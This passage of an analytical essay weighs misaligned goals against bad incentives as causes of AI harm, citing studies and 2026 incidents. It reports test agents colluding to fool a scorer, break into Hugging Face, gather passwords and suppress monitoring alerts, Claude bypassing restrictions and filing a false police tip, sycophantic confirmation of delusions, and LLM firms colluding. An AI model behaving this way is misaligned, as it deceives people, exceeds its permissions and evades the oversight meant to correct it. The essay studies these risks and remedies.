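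Human controllers may at least be easier to satisfy than a machine with unlimited goals. A ruler who wanted palaces and safety could feed a whole population with a tiny part of a vast economy, but might be unwilling to spare even that if they feared a rival with an equally obedient army of machines.

### Obedient machines and coups

Faithful AI could therefore lead to a third outcome, in which a few people rule everyone else. Davidson thinks this is much more likely than everyone losing control. He finds gradual disempowerment most convincing in versions that either involve misaligned AI or leave power with a small group of people. He guesses that all humans losing power despite faithful AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

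He distinguishes two routes to such rule. In a coup, someone deliberately uses AI to take power illegally. The slower route needs no plan. Owners and officials let competition take its course, and other people lose their wages and then their political influence. Davidson is more worried about coups because he expects them to concentrate power further. The two routes may be hard to tell apart at the time. Duvenaud asked whether starting a company or a political party counts as a power grab, and noted that when change is slow, grabbing power looks much like growing to avoid being overtaken.

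A coup fits the goal-directed explanations, since someone intends it. Obedient AI makes this danger worse, because plotters have always had to worry about soldiers who refuse or inform on them, and obedient machines would do neither. A machine that refused to help with a coup would be safer for everyone else, but it would no longer be doing whatever its owner wanted.

A coup could also let an AI take power for itself, which faithful AI was supposed to prevent. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to keep the AI under control. If that trust were misplaced, the AI could keep the power.

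### What evidence would settle this?

Much of the disagreement is about how far staying in control puts owners at a competitive disadvantage. If AI becomes more faithful, owners should be able to check it less often without harm, and cautious companies should keep up with reckless ones. Critch's account predicts instead that cautious companies will fall further behind as business speeds up. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI and how much money AI spends without supervision. These figures would measure delegation, but Davidson would expect a lot of it in a good future too. A more informative measure would be how often owners try to reverse an AI's decision and fail.

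It also matters whose side an AI takes when its user, operator and developer want different things. Greenblatt assumes that people can get AI that represents them, but he doesn't expect this to happen automatically. His main proposal in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025) is to make developers give other firms deep enough access to their models to adapt them to different people's interests. Kulveit doubts that anyone is seriously trying to align AI to individuals. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Greenblatt wondered whether the paper's authors expected that people wouldn't get such representatives or that the representatives would fail. One author confirmed that it was more the second, so evidence that everyone had a loyal AI wouldn't be enough to change their minds.

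The number of parties who would have to agree is easier to observe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a figure of 88 per cent for the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in companies' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. Three companies can negotiate more easily than a hundred, but a small group planning a coup would also have fewer companies to infiltrate, and one fault could affect a large part of the economy at once.

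Finally, we don't yet know whether rivals can check each other's AI systems. Davidson, trying to make the best case for the view he doubts, describes two countries whose AI systems are trying to agree on a treaty. Each would have to inspect the other's training data and code to be sure that nobody had hidden anything. Neither country will let a foreign AI look, because it might pass on what it learns, and nobody can rule that out without first inspecting that AI. If engineers solve this problem, faithful AI advisers could make agreements much easier to reach. Otherwise, two governments could each have excellent advice and still be unable to trust each other.

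## What do today's AI agents and AI companies do under pressure?

Critch, Christiano and their critics argued mostly from stories and simple models, because the systems they had in mind don't exist yet. But less capable AI agents already work under pressure to sell things, pass tests and please users, and the companies that build them compete hard. We can look at how these agents and companies behave to see whether the mechanisms in the stories operate at all, although this can't settle what far more capable systems would do.

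### Training models to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Llama and Qwen, to compete for an audience by writing sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for American congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing versions. Another language model played 20 people, who each commented on the versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They did not reward either writing model for lying, and they instructed both to be truthful.

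The table shows the results of the second method. A win rate of 50 per cent means the trained model did no better than the original. Messages count as "deceptive" if a third model judged that they misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Setting | Model | Win rate against the original | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
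| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases. The paper's abstract reports relative increases, which sound larger. Its 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, for example, means about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The abstract also pairs some gains with harms from a different model or training method. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. Some of it was subtle, such as one trained model's post that put the deaths in a bombing at 80 when the news story reported at least 78.

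This is selection, as with the hauliers who skimped on brakes. Training reinforces whatever wins, including some false claims. The gains extended from simulated customers to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

It is less clear that lying made the models more successful. Qwen made misleading pitches 40 per cent more often but sold hardly any more, and Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell by more than a quarter. El and Zou report a strong correlation between success and harmful content in eight of ten comparisons, but each comparison includes only the original model and two trained versions. Training a model on randomly chosen pitches would help to show how much of the change came from competition.

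The simulated customers also couldn't return a product, warn their friends or sue, so the experiment tests competition without enforcement. A far more capable model would probably be better at finding lies that nobody notices, but it might also be better at following the instruction not to lie. An experiment with two small models can't show which effect would matter more.

### A firm staffed by copies of one model

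Dividing work among AI agents can make them behave worse even without competitors. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of agents that all ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

Ten of the twelve jobs were for a consultancy, where managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based these ten jobs on conduct that American regulators had acted against. One client wanted a regional bank to make more profit, which the lender Countrywide had achieved through discriminatory lending. Another wanted to sell more painkillers.

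The other two jobs were for a software team. The first was to recommend news articles that would get as many views as possible, from a collection where false stories tended to get more views. The second was to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Shen and colleagues scored the results from 0 to 1 for business success and for ethics. For the consultancy, ethics meant following the published principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. For the software, it meant recommending fewer false stories or missing fewer cases of sepsis. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's.

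| Job | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, the teams got better business results but behaved less ethically than single agents in all three settings. Single agents refused more of the consultancy jobs, but that explains only about a fifth of the difference in ethics. People who read 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also rated the teams' work as less ethical.

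The transcripts show the problem of many hands. Managers split each job into pieces and didn't mention ethics in the instructions for each one. Agents that saw the whole job raised concerns, but those preparing financial projections or searching the web just did their part. When an agent objected by email, its colleagues ignored it and then stopped writing to it, so the proposal went ahead without it. In the software team, one agent approved a colleague's plan to promote as much misinformation as possible, even though its own program was more balanced.

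Shen and colleagues also tested 90 consultancies with different structures, each with 3 to 16 agents, and found that the structure made little difference. The choice of model mattered much more. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethical gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis jobs but was as large as before in the news job. The OpenAI models they tested mostly showed no gap, but this is hardly reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored badly on ethics even when it worked alone.

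So a team of well-behaved agents can behave badly, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect of institutions, and better models can remove much of the problem, as Christiano would expect. We can't tell from the study whether the problem would return in jobs too large for any one agent to understand as a whole, which are the jobs where companies would most want a team.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

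In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment, exploit one particular flaw in a program and bring back a secret code as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks could not be solved as intended.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another, and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into its internal systems. OpenAI did not know that its agents were doing this, according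 to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The agents were mainly trying to pass their test. They had already worked out the secret codes another way, but expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators used an AI model to sort these motives and had no time to check its work carefully.

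The agents attacked in response to an incentive that they wrongly believed existed. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read the agents' records, so they could have passed by just handing in the codes.

By the obstacle test, the agents were clearly pursuing a passing score. When the intended solution proved impossible, they found the code another way, and when they thought the scorer would reject it, they worked on several ways at once to fool it. They were less determined to break into Hugging Face for its own sake. One leading agent seems to have lost interest when the attack produced nothing it could use. After Hugging Face locked the agents out, some of those still running just waited or told the others that their access had stopped working.

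The result of the replacement test depends on what we replace. Without the agent that started the main message board, another agent would probably have started one, since agents had set up a different board a few hours earlier and had used others during training since May. Removing the agents that coordinated the attack might have done more. Activity dropped sharply after they stopped running on 12 July, but many other agents stopped at the same time and the attack hadn't found what they wanted, so we can't tell what caused the drop. Replacing the impossible tasks with possible ones would probably have prevented much of the trouble, because the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

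So the incident shows both a bad incentive and the pursuit of a goal, as in Colombia, where rewarding soldiers for bodies led them to plan murders. But wanting to pass doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some deliberately risked failing their own task to get information that could help only the others. Many of them thought they had already ruined their chances, but one with plenty of time left gave up its run after others urged it to. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to cooperate in certain situations, which may be why they helped so readily.

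Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused entirely, and found none that tried to warn a human. An objection from another agent could still have some effect. One agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another vetoed this as manipulation, and the first obeyed.

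The incident supports part of Bostrom's argument, because 66 of the 100 agents also showed a broader interest in obtaining passwords or computing infrastructure. Their final goal was only to pass a test, but they still sought resources that might help. Gallow's milk-fetching AI has no reason to do this, but it also has a task it can complete. The agents worked together over several days, which also suggests that a group can stay on course better than Hägele and colleagues' results for single models might imply.

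However, nothing in the investigation suggests that these agents wanted power for any purpose beyond the test, or that they planned to keep it afterwards. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the test, and about 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that it did not intend to sell. The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour, which we would need to know to tell whether more capable systems would do something similar for higher stakes. METR had asked for that kind of inquiry before the report appeared. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies record such incidents and, ideally, let outside researchers look for the motives behind the worst of them and where those motives came from.

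### Claude on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In most cases a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), models had exploited flaws in outside servers and bypassed restrictions on paid data.

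In a different kind of failure, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives the date as 18 July. The model had to think up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages, about the killing, had a form for sending information to the police. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

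The model was producing a plausible example of how to use a form, and there is no sign that it was trying to mislead detectives. The closest human equivalent is negligence. The cases in which models got round restrictions look more like what the agents at Hugging Face did, because the model found another route to a result when its first was blocked.

Anthropic chose which cases to describe, and we can't infer from a few striking examples how often Claude stops when it meets a restriction. The tip does illustrate Marklund and colleagues' point that designers can prohibit only the mistakes they think of. A spam filter caught this mistake, but someone would have to notice sooner if a much more capable agent with more authority were just as careless.

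### What users reward

Users put pressure on AI models too, because developers train models partly on how people rate the answers. *Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It describes people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

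A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which Claude endorsed a doubtful belief, passed moral judgements on a user's behalf or took over a personal decision. Another Claude model rated each of these as absent, mild, moderate or severe, and more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

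Distortion of people's beliefs was the most common severe problem, occurring in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. In some of the affected conversations studied, Claude told users who believed they were victims of a conspiracy that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Moderate or severe potential for problems of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

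Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written. The true figures are probably higher, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't always go back and say so.

The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, including those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. They gave below-average ratings when they had acted on the advice and regretted it. So a company that trained its models only on these ratings could encourage delusions even if nobody there wanted to. This is a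 small example of the gap Christiano describes between what people want and what they can measure.

But companies can choose what to train on. Anthropic also uses a scoring model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to bring out disempowering responses. This barely changed how common such responses were. Anthropic had therefore removed most of the incentive to flatter people but hadn't added an incentive to avoid flattering them.

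Between late 2024 and late 2025, the problem became more common in the rated conversations. The researchers can't say whether the models had changed, users had become more willing to confide in them, or different people were giving ratings. These conversations are also far from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which people lose influence over the world, since that can happen even to someone who sees the world accurately. The study does show that some people willingly hand over their judgement and like the result, so a more persuasive AI might not meet much resistance.

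### How much room do the companies have?

OpenAI had some warning before the break-in. On 4 July its agents' activity overloaded an internal system and caused an outage. The company paused some tests, dealt with the weakness that had let agents take control of that system, and approved a restart on 7 July. The next day agents began leaving one another messages again. NASA's engineers responded similarly to damage to the shuttle's boosters, fixing the fault they had found and carrying on. But Wijk and colleagues weren't asked to judge OpenAI's decisions, and their report doesn't establish how much the staff knew about the earlier messages or whether competition made them hurry.

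After the summer's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down for a while. In *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Axios reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped some training and some cybersecurity tests, and that OpenAI had paused some work on its models over safety concerns. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it has added software that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test and alerts a person.

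Anthropic also repeated its view that the development of the most advanced AI needed broader pacing. This fits the safeguard example, in which a firm would gain from a rule that bound everybody but loses by holding back alone. Calling for such a rule requires little sacrifice, and a company might do it for the publicity. The pauses are better evidence because they took effect without any general rule, but they were partial and short.

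Commercial caution could also explain the pauses. Customers don't want agents that break into other companies' systems, and another incident so soon after the break-in would have been expensive. A harder test would be a model that, like DuPont's PFOA, was very profitable, pleased its customers and endangered only other people. We can't tell from what either company did that summer how it would treat such a model.

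Anthropic and OpenAI have at least been more open than DuPont was. Anthropic employees wrote much of *Who's in Charge?* and of the study by Shen and colleagues, both of which found faults in Anthropic's models. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, although the agreed scope was narrow and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. But publishing a study usually costs a company much less than holding back a product.

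Even a company that holds something back may not protect the public much. Suppose a company that lets anyone download its models made the next one worse at hacking before releasing it. This would be its last good chance to limit misuse, because it can't recall copies once they are out. But a criminal who found the model too weak could look for another. By the replacement test, one company's restraint prevents an attack only if no other available model would be good enough to use for it.

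The pauses show that AI companies have some freedom to choose, like the firms with comfortable profits that could afford a safeguard, but not how long that freedom will last. If the ability of the best models doubles every eight months, a company that delays a model by a month and a half ends up about 12 per cent less capable than a rival that kept going. If AI speeds up research so much that ability doubles every month, the same delay leaves it about 65 per cent less capable. A company that delays a risky model today may therefore find the same delay much harder to accept later, even if its managers are just as cautious.

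## What would each account have us do?

People who fear AI systems with bad goals want developers to shape and check each system's goals, and to limit what it can do until the checks are good enough. People who blame incentives want to change what companies and governments gain by taking risks.

| | If the danger is an AI with bad goals | If the danger is bad incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Train the system to want the right things, and test whether it deceives people | Hold every developer to the same standard, so that caution doesn't cost anyone customers |
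| In use | Monitor the system, and limit its access to money and computers | Publish incidents, and fine companies that hide them |
| After an incident | Find out what the system was trying to do, and retrain it | Find out who gained from the risk, and make them pay for the harm |

Critch considers the two approaches compatible, and we probably need both. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) accept that an AI with the wrong objective is a real concern, but point out that systems that do exactly what their designers specified can still cause harm together. They imagine three AI booking services in San Francisco that learn to make phantom reservations so that their own users always get a table. The restaurants' software responds by overbooking, and one Friday evening hundreds of people can't get into "fully booked" restaurants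 that have empty tables. Making each service more loyal to its users wouldn't help. Charging a deposit for every booking probably would, although it only influences systems that can't avoid paying it.

### Where the remedies conflict

One way to end a race between AI projects is to merge them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed that a single international consortium should develop the most advanced AI while everyone else stopped. Nobody in the consortium would need to hurry. But if its leaders or its AI tried to seize power, no rival of similar strength could stop them.

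Suppose that each of five rival projects has a 4 per cent chance of causing a disaster by hurrying, and that merging them would leave a single project with a 1 per cent chance. Suppose too that the leaders of any project have a 3 per cent chance of trying to seize power, and that rivals would defeat nine attempts in ten. With five projects, the chance of a disaster from hurrying is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.96<sup>5</sup>), and the chance of a successful seizure of power is about 1.5 per cent. Merging cuts the chance of a disaster to 1 per cent but doubles the chance of a successful seizure to 3 per cent, because no rivals remain to stop one. On these invented numbers, merging is much safer. But controlling the world's only project would be tempting, and if that raised the chance of an attempt to 20 per cent, merging would be slightly more dangerous than keeping the projects separate.

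The remedies also conflict over secrecy. Outsiders couldn't restrain DuPont because they didn't know what it knew, which is a reason to publish as much as possible about AI systems and how companies monitor them. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for information about how a scorer worked, and a published description of a monitor would likewise help any system trying to get past it.

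### Two harms that people did stop

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which protects people from skin cancer. Governments agreed to limit these chemicals in the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). Later amendments required rich countries to stop using CFCs from 1996, apart from a few essential uses, and gave developing countries until 2010. Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by more than 95 per cent.

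Sunstein attributes much of this success to the treaty's low cost and large expected benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controls would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth $3,575 billion if other countries joined, or $1,373 billion if it acted alone. The firm in the safeguard example has to pay $1 million to save itself $100,000. The United States expected to get back 65 times what it spent even if it acted alone, so it wasn't in a trap. The agency favoured controls and may have exaggerated the benefits, but probably not by a factor of 65.

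American manufacturers began to accept controls on CFCs in 1986, when they were making progress on substitutes. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had decided in 1984 to go on polluting with PFOA, but in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Its managers' values probably hadn't changed in those four years, but the company now had something else to sell. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, calls the treaty a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers and contrasts it with the delayed phase-out of the pesticide methyl bromide under the same treaty.

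Developing countries used few CFCs but wanted more, and production could have moved there. The treaty gave them ten extra years and a fund that began with $240 million. It also obliged members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to get countries to join, make them comply and require deep cuts, all at once. Trade penalties can help get countries to join.

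Suppose, for example, that the hundred firms around the lake also trade with one another, and losing a trading partner costs a firm $100,000. Firms that pay for the safeguard refuse to trade with firms that don't.

| Other firms that have joined | Cost of joining ($ million) | Cost of staying out ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.9 in lost trade + 0.9 for the safeguard = 6.8 | 4.0 in lost trade |
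| 60 | 3.9 in lost trade + 0.9 for the safeguard = 4.8 | 6.0 in lost trade |

A firm stays out when there are 40 members but joins when there are 60. Each new member gives the remaining firms more reason to join, so the early members matter most. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, the first 46 countries to ratify the Montreal Protocol included all the major producers, and every country had joined by 2009. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that none has left.

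In *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, Swanson and Mason (2002) compared estimates of CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the Montreal Protocol made a difference, although some economists have argued that such treaties only record what countries would have done anyway.

Leaded petrol lasted much longer. Doctors warned about it in 1925, but Japan didn't finish phasing it out until 1983 and the European Union until 2000, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*. In 2002, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and its partners began a campaign against leaded petrol, 117 countries still used it. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) describes how the campaign invested in refinery upgrades and overcame resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers. In Ghana, the government became more determined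 to act after tests showed high levels of lead in people's blood. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, stopped in July 2021.

This campaign succeeded without a treaty that penalised outsiders. Lead from exhausts mostly harms people nearby, so a country that banned leaded petrol got most of the benefit whatever its neighbours did. The difficulty was inside each country, where some companies profited from lead and the public bore the harm, like the town downriver from the firms.

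### Could the same methods work for AI?

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe substitute | Yes, once companies had developed one | Yes | Not yet |
| Something inspectors can measure | Production and trade | Lead in fuel and blood | Computing power, but hardly people's loss of influence |
| Few producers | Yes | Few makers of the additive, many refineries | Few makers of the most capable systems |
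| Trade penalties | Yes | No | Possible, by withholding chips |

Advanced AI partly meets the conditions about measurement, producers and trade. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) credits much of the Montreal Protocol's success to limits on producing and consuming particular chemicals, which are easier to measure than the treaty's effect on the ozone layer. An AI treaty could similarly limit computing power instead of measuring danger. But *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that countries would have to let others check what their computers were doing, which many would see as a threat to their sovereignty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI develops faster, involves more kinds of organisations and has more immediate effects on competition.

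The lack of a substitute looks like the biggest problem. A refrigerator without CFCs still keeps food cold, but a company that gives up the most capable AI loses what it was paying for. The closest substitute would be an AI that is just as capable and reliably does what people want. Research on AI systems' goals could therefore also make a treaty easier to reach.

Acting alone would also achieve less with AI than with CFCs. The United States used nearly half the world's CFCs, so it could prevent much of the damage by itself. But if one dangerous AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, a country that stops building such systems may gain little unless its rivals stop too.

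Time is another problem. Rowland and Molina's warning came 36 years before the 2010 deadline, and the doctors' warning came 96 years before the end of leaded petrol.

### Fining AI firms that collude

Changing the rules for AI agents may be quicker than negotiating a treaty. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training can't guarantee an agent's goals, so people should also make good behaviour the agent's best option. They propose a *governance graph*, a public set of rules that defines an agent's possible statuses, such as "active" or "suspended", the evidence required to move it from one to another, and the penalty that follows.

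Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a governance graph in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. They simulated a *Cournot market*, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, made the same two products, and each could make one of them more cheaply than its rival. The models couldn't talk to each other, but they could see past prices and quantities, so they could learn to divide the market, each leaving one product to the other.

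The experiment copied an earlier one in which the price of each product was 100 minus half its total output. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs were reversed. If both firms compete as well as they can, the cheaper producer of each product makes about 47 units, the other makes about 27, and the price is about 63. Each firm then earns about 1,444 per round from the two products. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product, sells them at 70 and earns 1,800. Collusion therefore earns each firm about 356 more per round, while customers get fewer units at a higher price.

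Under the governance graph, a program monitored the market and punished violations with a warning, then fines, and in rare cases suspension for a few rounds. Firms could regain good standing by competing again. A fine of S deters collusion if pS is at least 356, where p is the chance of having to pay it. Fines started at 35 per cent of the round's profit, which would be 630 here, so p would have to be at least 0.56. For repeated violations, fines rose to 100 per cent, and a p of about 0.2 would be enough.

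Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the models' instructions, and monitoring and sanctions. They scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban only | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
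| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference, and when both firms used GPT-5 Mini, they colluded more with the ban than without it. Sanctions worked much better, but largely because the program kept imposing them. It issued 427 fines, and only 9 of the 90 runs passed without any warning or penalty.

The results may exaggerate how much the firms' behaviour improved, because the program looked for concentrated markets and specialised firms, the same two features the researchers used to score collusion. Some firms may have learned to stay below the thresholds without really competing, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiment also doesn't show that training fails, because the written ban was only an instruction. Making the fines a share of profit was a good choice. In Mohseni's model, a fixed penalty stops working as an AI's output grows,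 but a percentage penalty grows with it, provided somebody can still collect it.

These firms also couldn't leave the market and return under another name. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that human institutions often rely on people's lasting identities and reputations, whereas somebody can copy, replace or alter an AI agent. Suspending an agent for five rounds achieves nothing if its owner can immediately start a fresh copy. Törnberg would therefore hold the people or organisations that run agents accountable, and keep records of what each agent did and which model it used. In a scientific journal for AI authors, for example, the agents' operators would have to earn credits by reviewing other papers before submitting their own.

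He also warns that whoever enforces the rules may become biased or fall under the influence of those they are supposed to control. He wants them to record their decisions and allow independent appeals. Several AI monitors may not help much, because those built on the same model can all make the same mistake.

### Taking the developers to court

Lawsuits are one way to make the operators pay. On 12 November 2026 a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair competition law. Swenson reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) that they asked a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models. Four days later California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants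 a court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation and take any profits from the alleged violations.

The penalties alone might not deter anyone. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests. If a court counted 80 violations, each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $200,000. Losing profits or having to change how it tests models would matter much more to OpenAI. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports an OpenAI spokesman's objection that California was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The spokesman has a point about incentives, since a burden on one company helps its rivals. The nonprofits' suit would restrain five companies, but not their foreign competitors.

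Liability also works badly for the worst outcomes. A company can't lose more than it owns, and after an existential catastrophe there might be nobody left to sue it. Courts would have to act on the risk, as the plaintiffs in both lawsuits have asked.

### Warning signs

Someone worried about bad goals should watch individual AI systems. Worrying signs include doing badly on a test on purpose, behaving better when the system detects signs of a test, collecting passwords or computing power that its task doesn't require, and interfering with monitors. Boone writes that California's complaint cites OpenAI's finding that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A system that kept finding new ways round a restriction would be more alarming than one that made many careless mistakes.

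Someone worried about incentives should watch the companies and the people who depend on them. Developers might shorten their safety tests after a rival's release, disclose a shrinking share of their incidents, or loosen a limit just as they are about to exceed it, as DuPont did. California alleges that OpenAI had made public only 27 of the incidents it admitted to investigators. Trivedi and colleagues suggest watching for lost skills, for example by checking whether radiologists who work with AI get worse at finding what it misses. In markets, the program that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used also checked whether firms suddenly changed their output in the same direction or kept their outputs unusually similar for several rounds.

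Some behaviour fits both explanations. An AI that hides a mistake may have a goal of its own, or it may have learned that admitting mistakes gets it low marks. An observer can investigate by giving the same job to different models and different jobs to the same model. In the Cournot market, all six pairings of models tended to collude when there were no rules, which suggests that the incentives led to the collusion. If one model hid its mistakes even in jobs where admitting them had no penalty, its goals would be the more likely cause.
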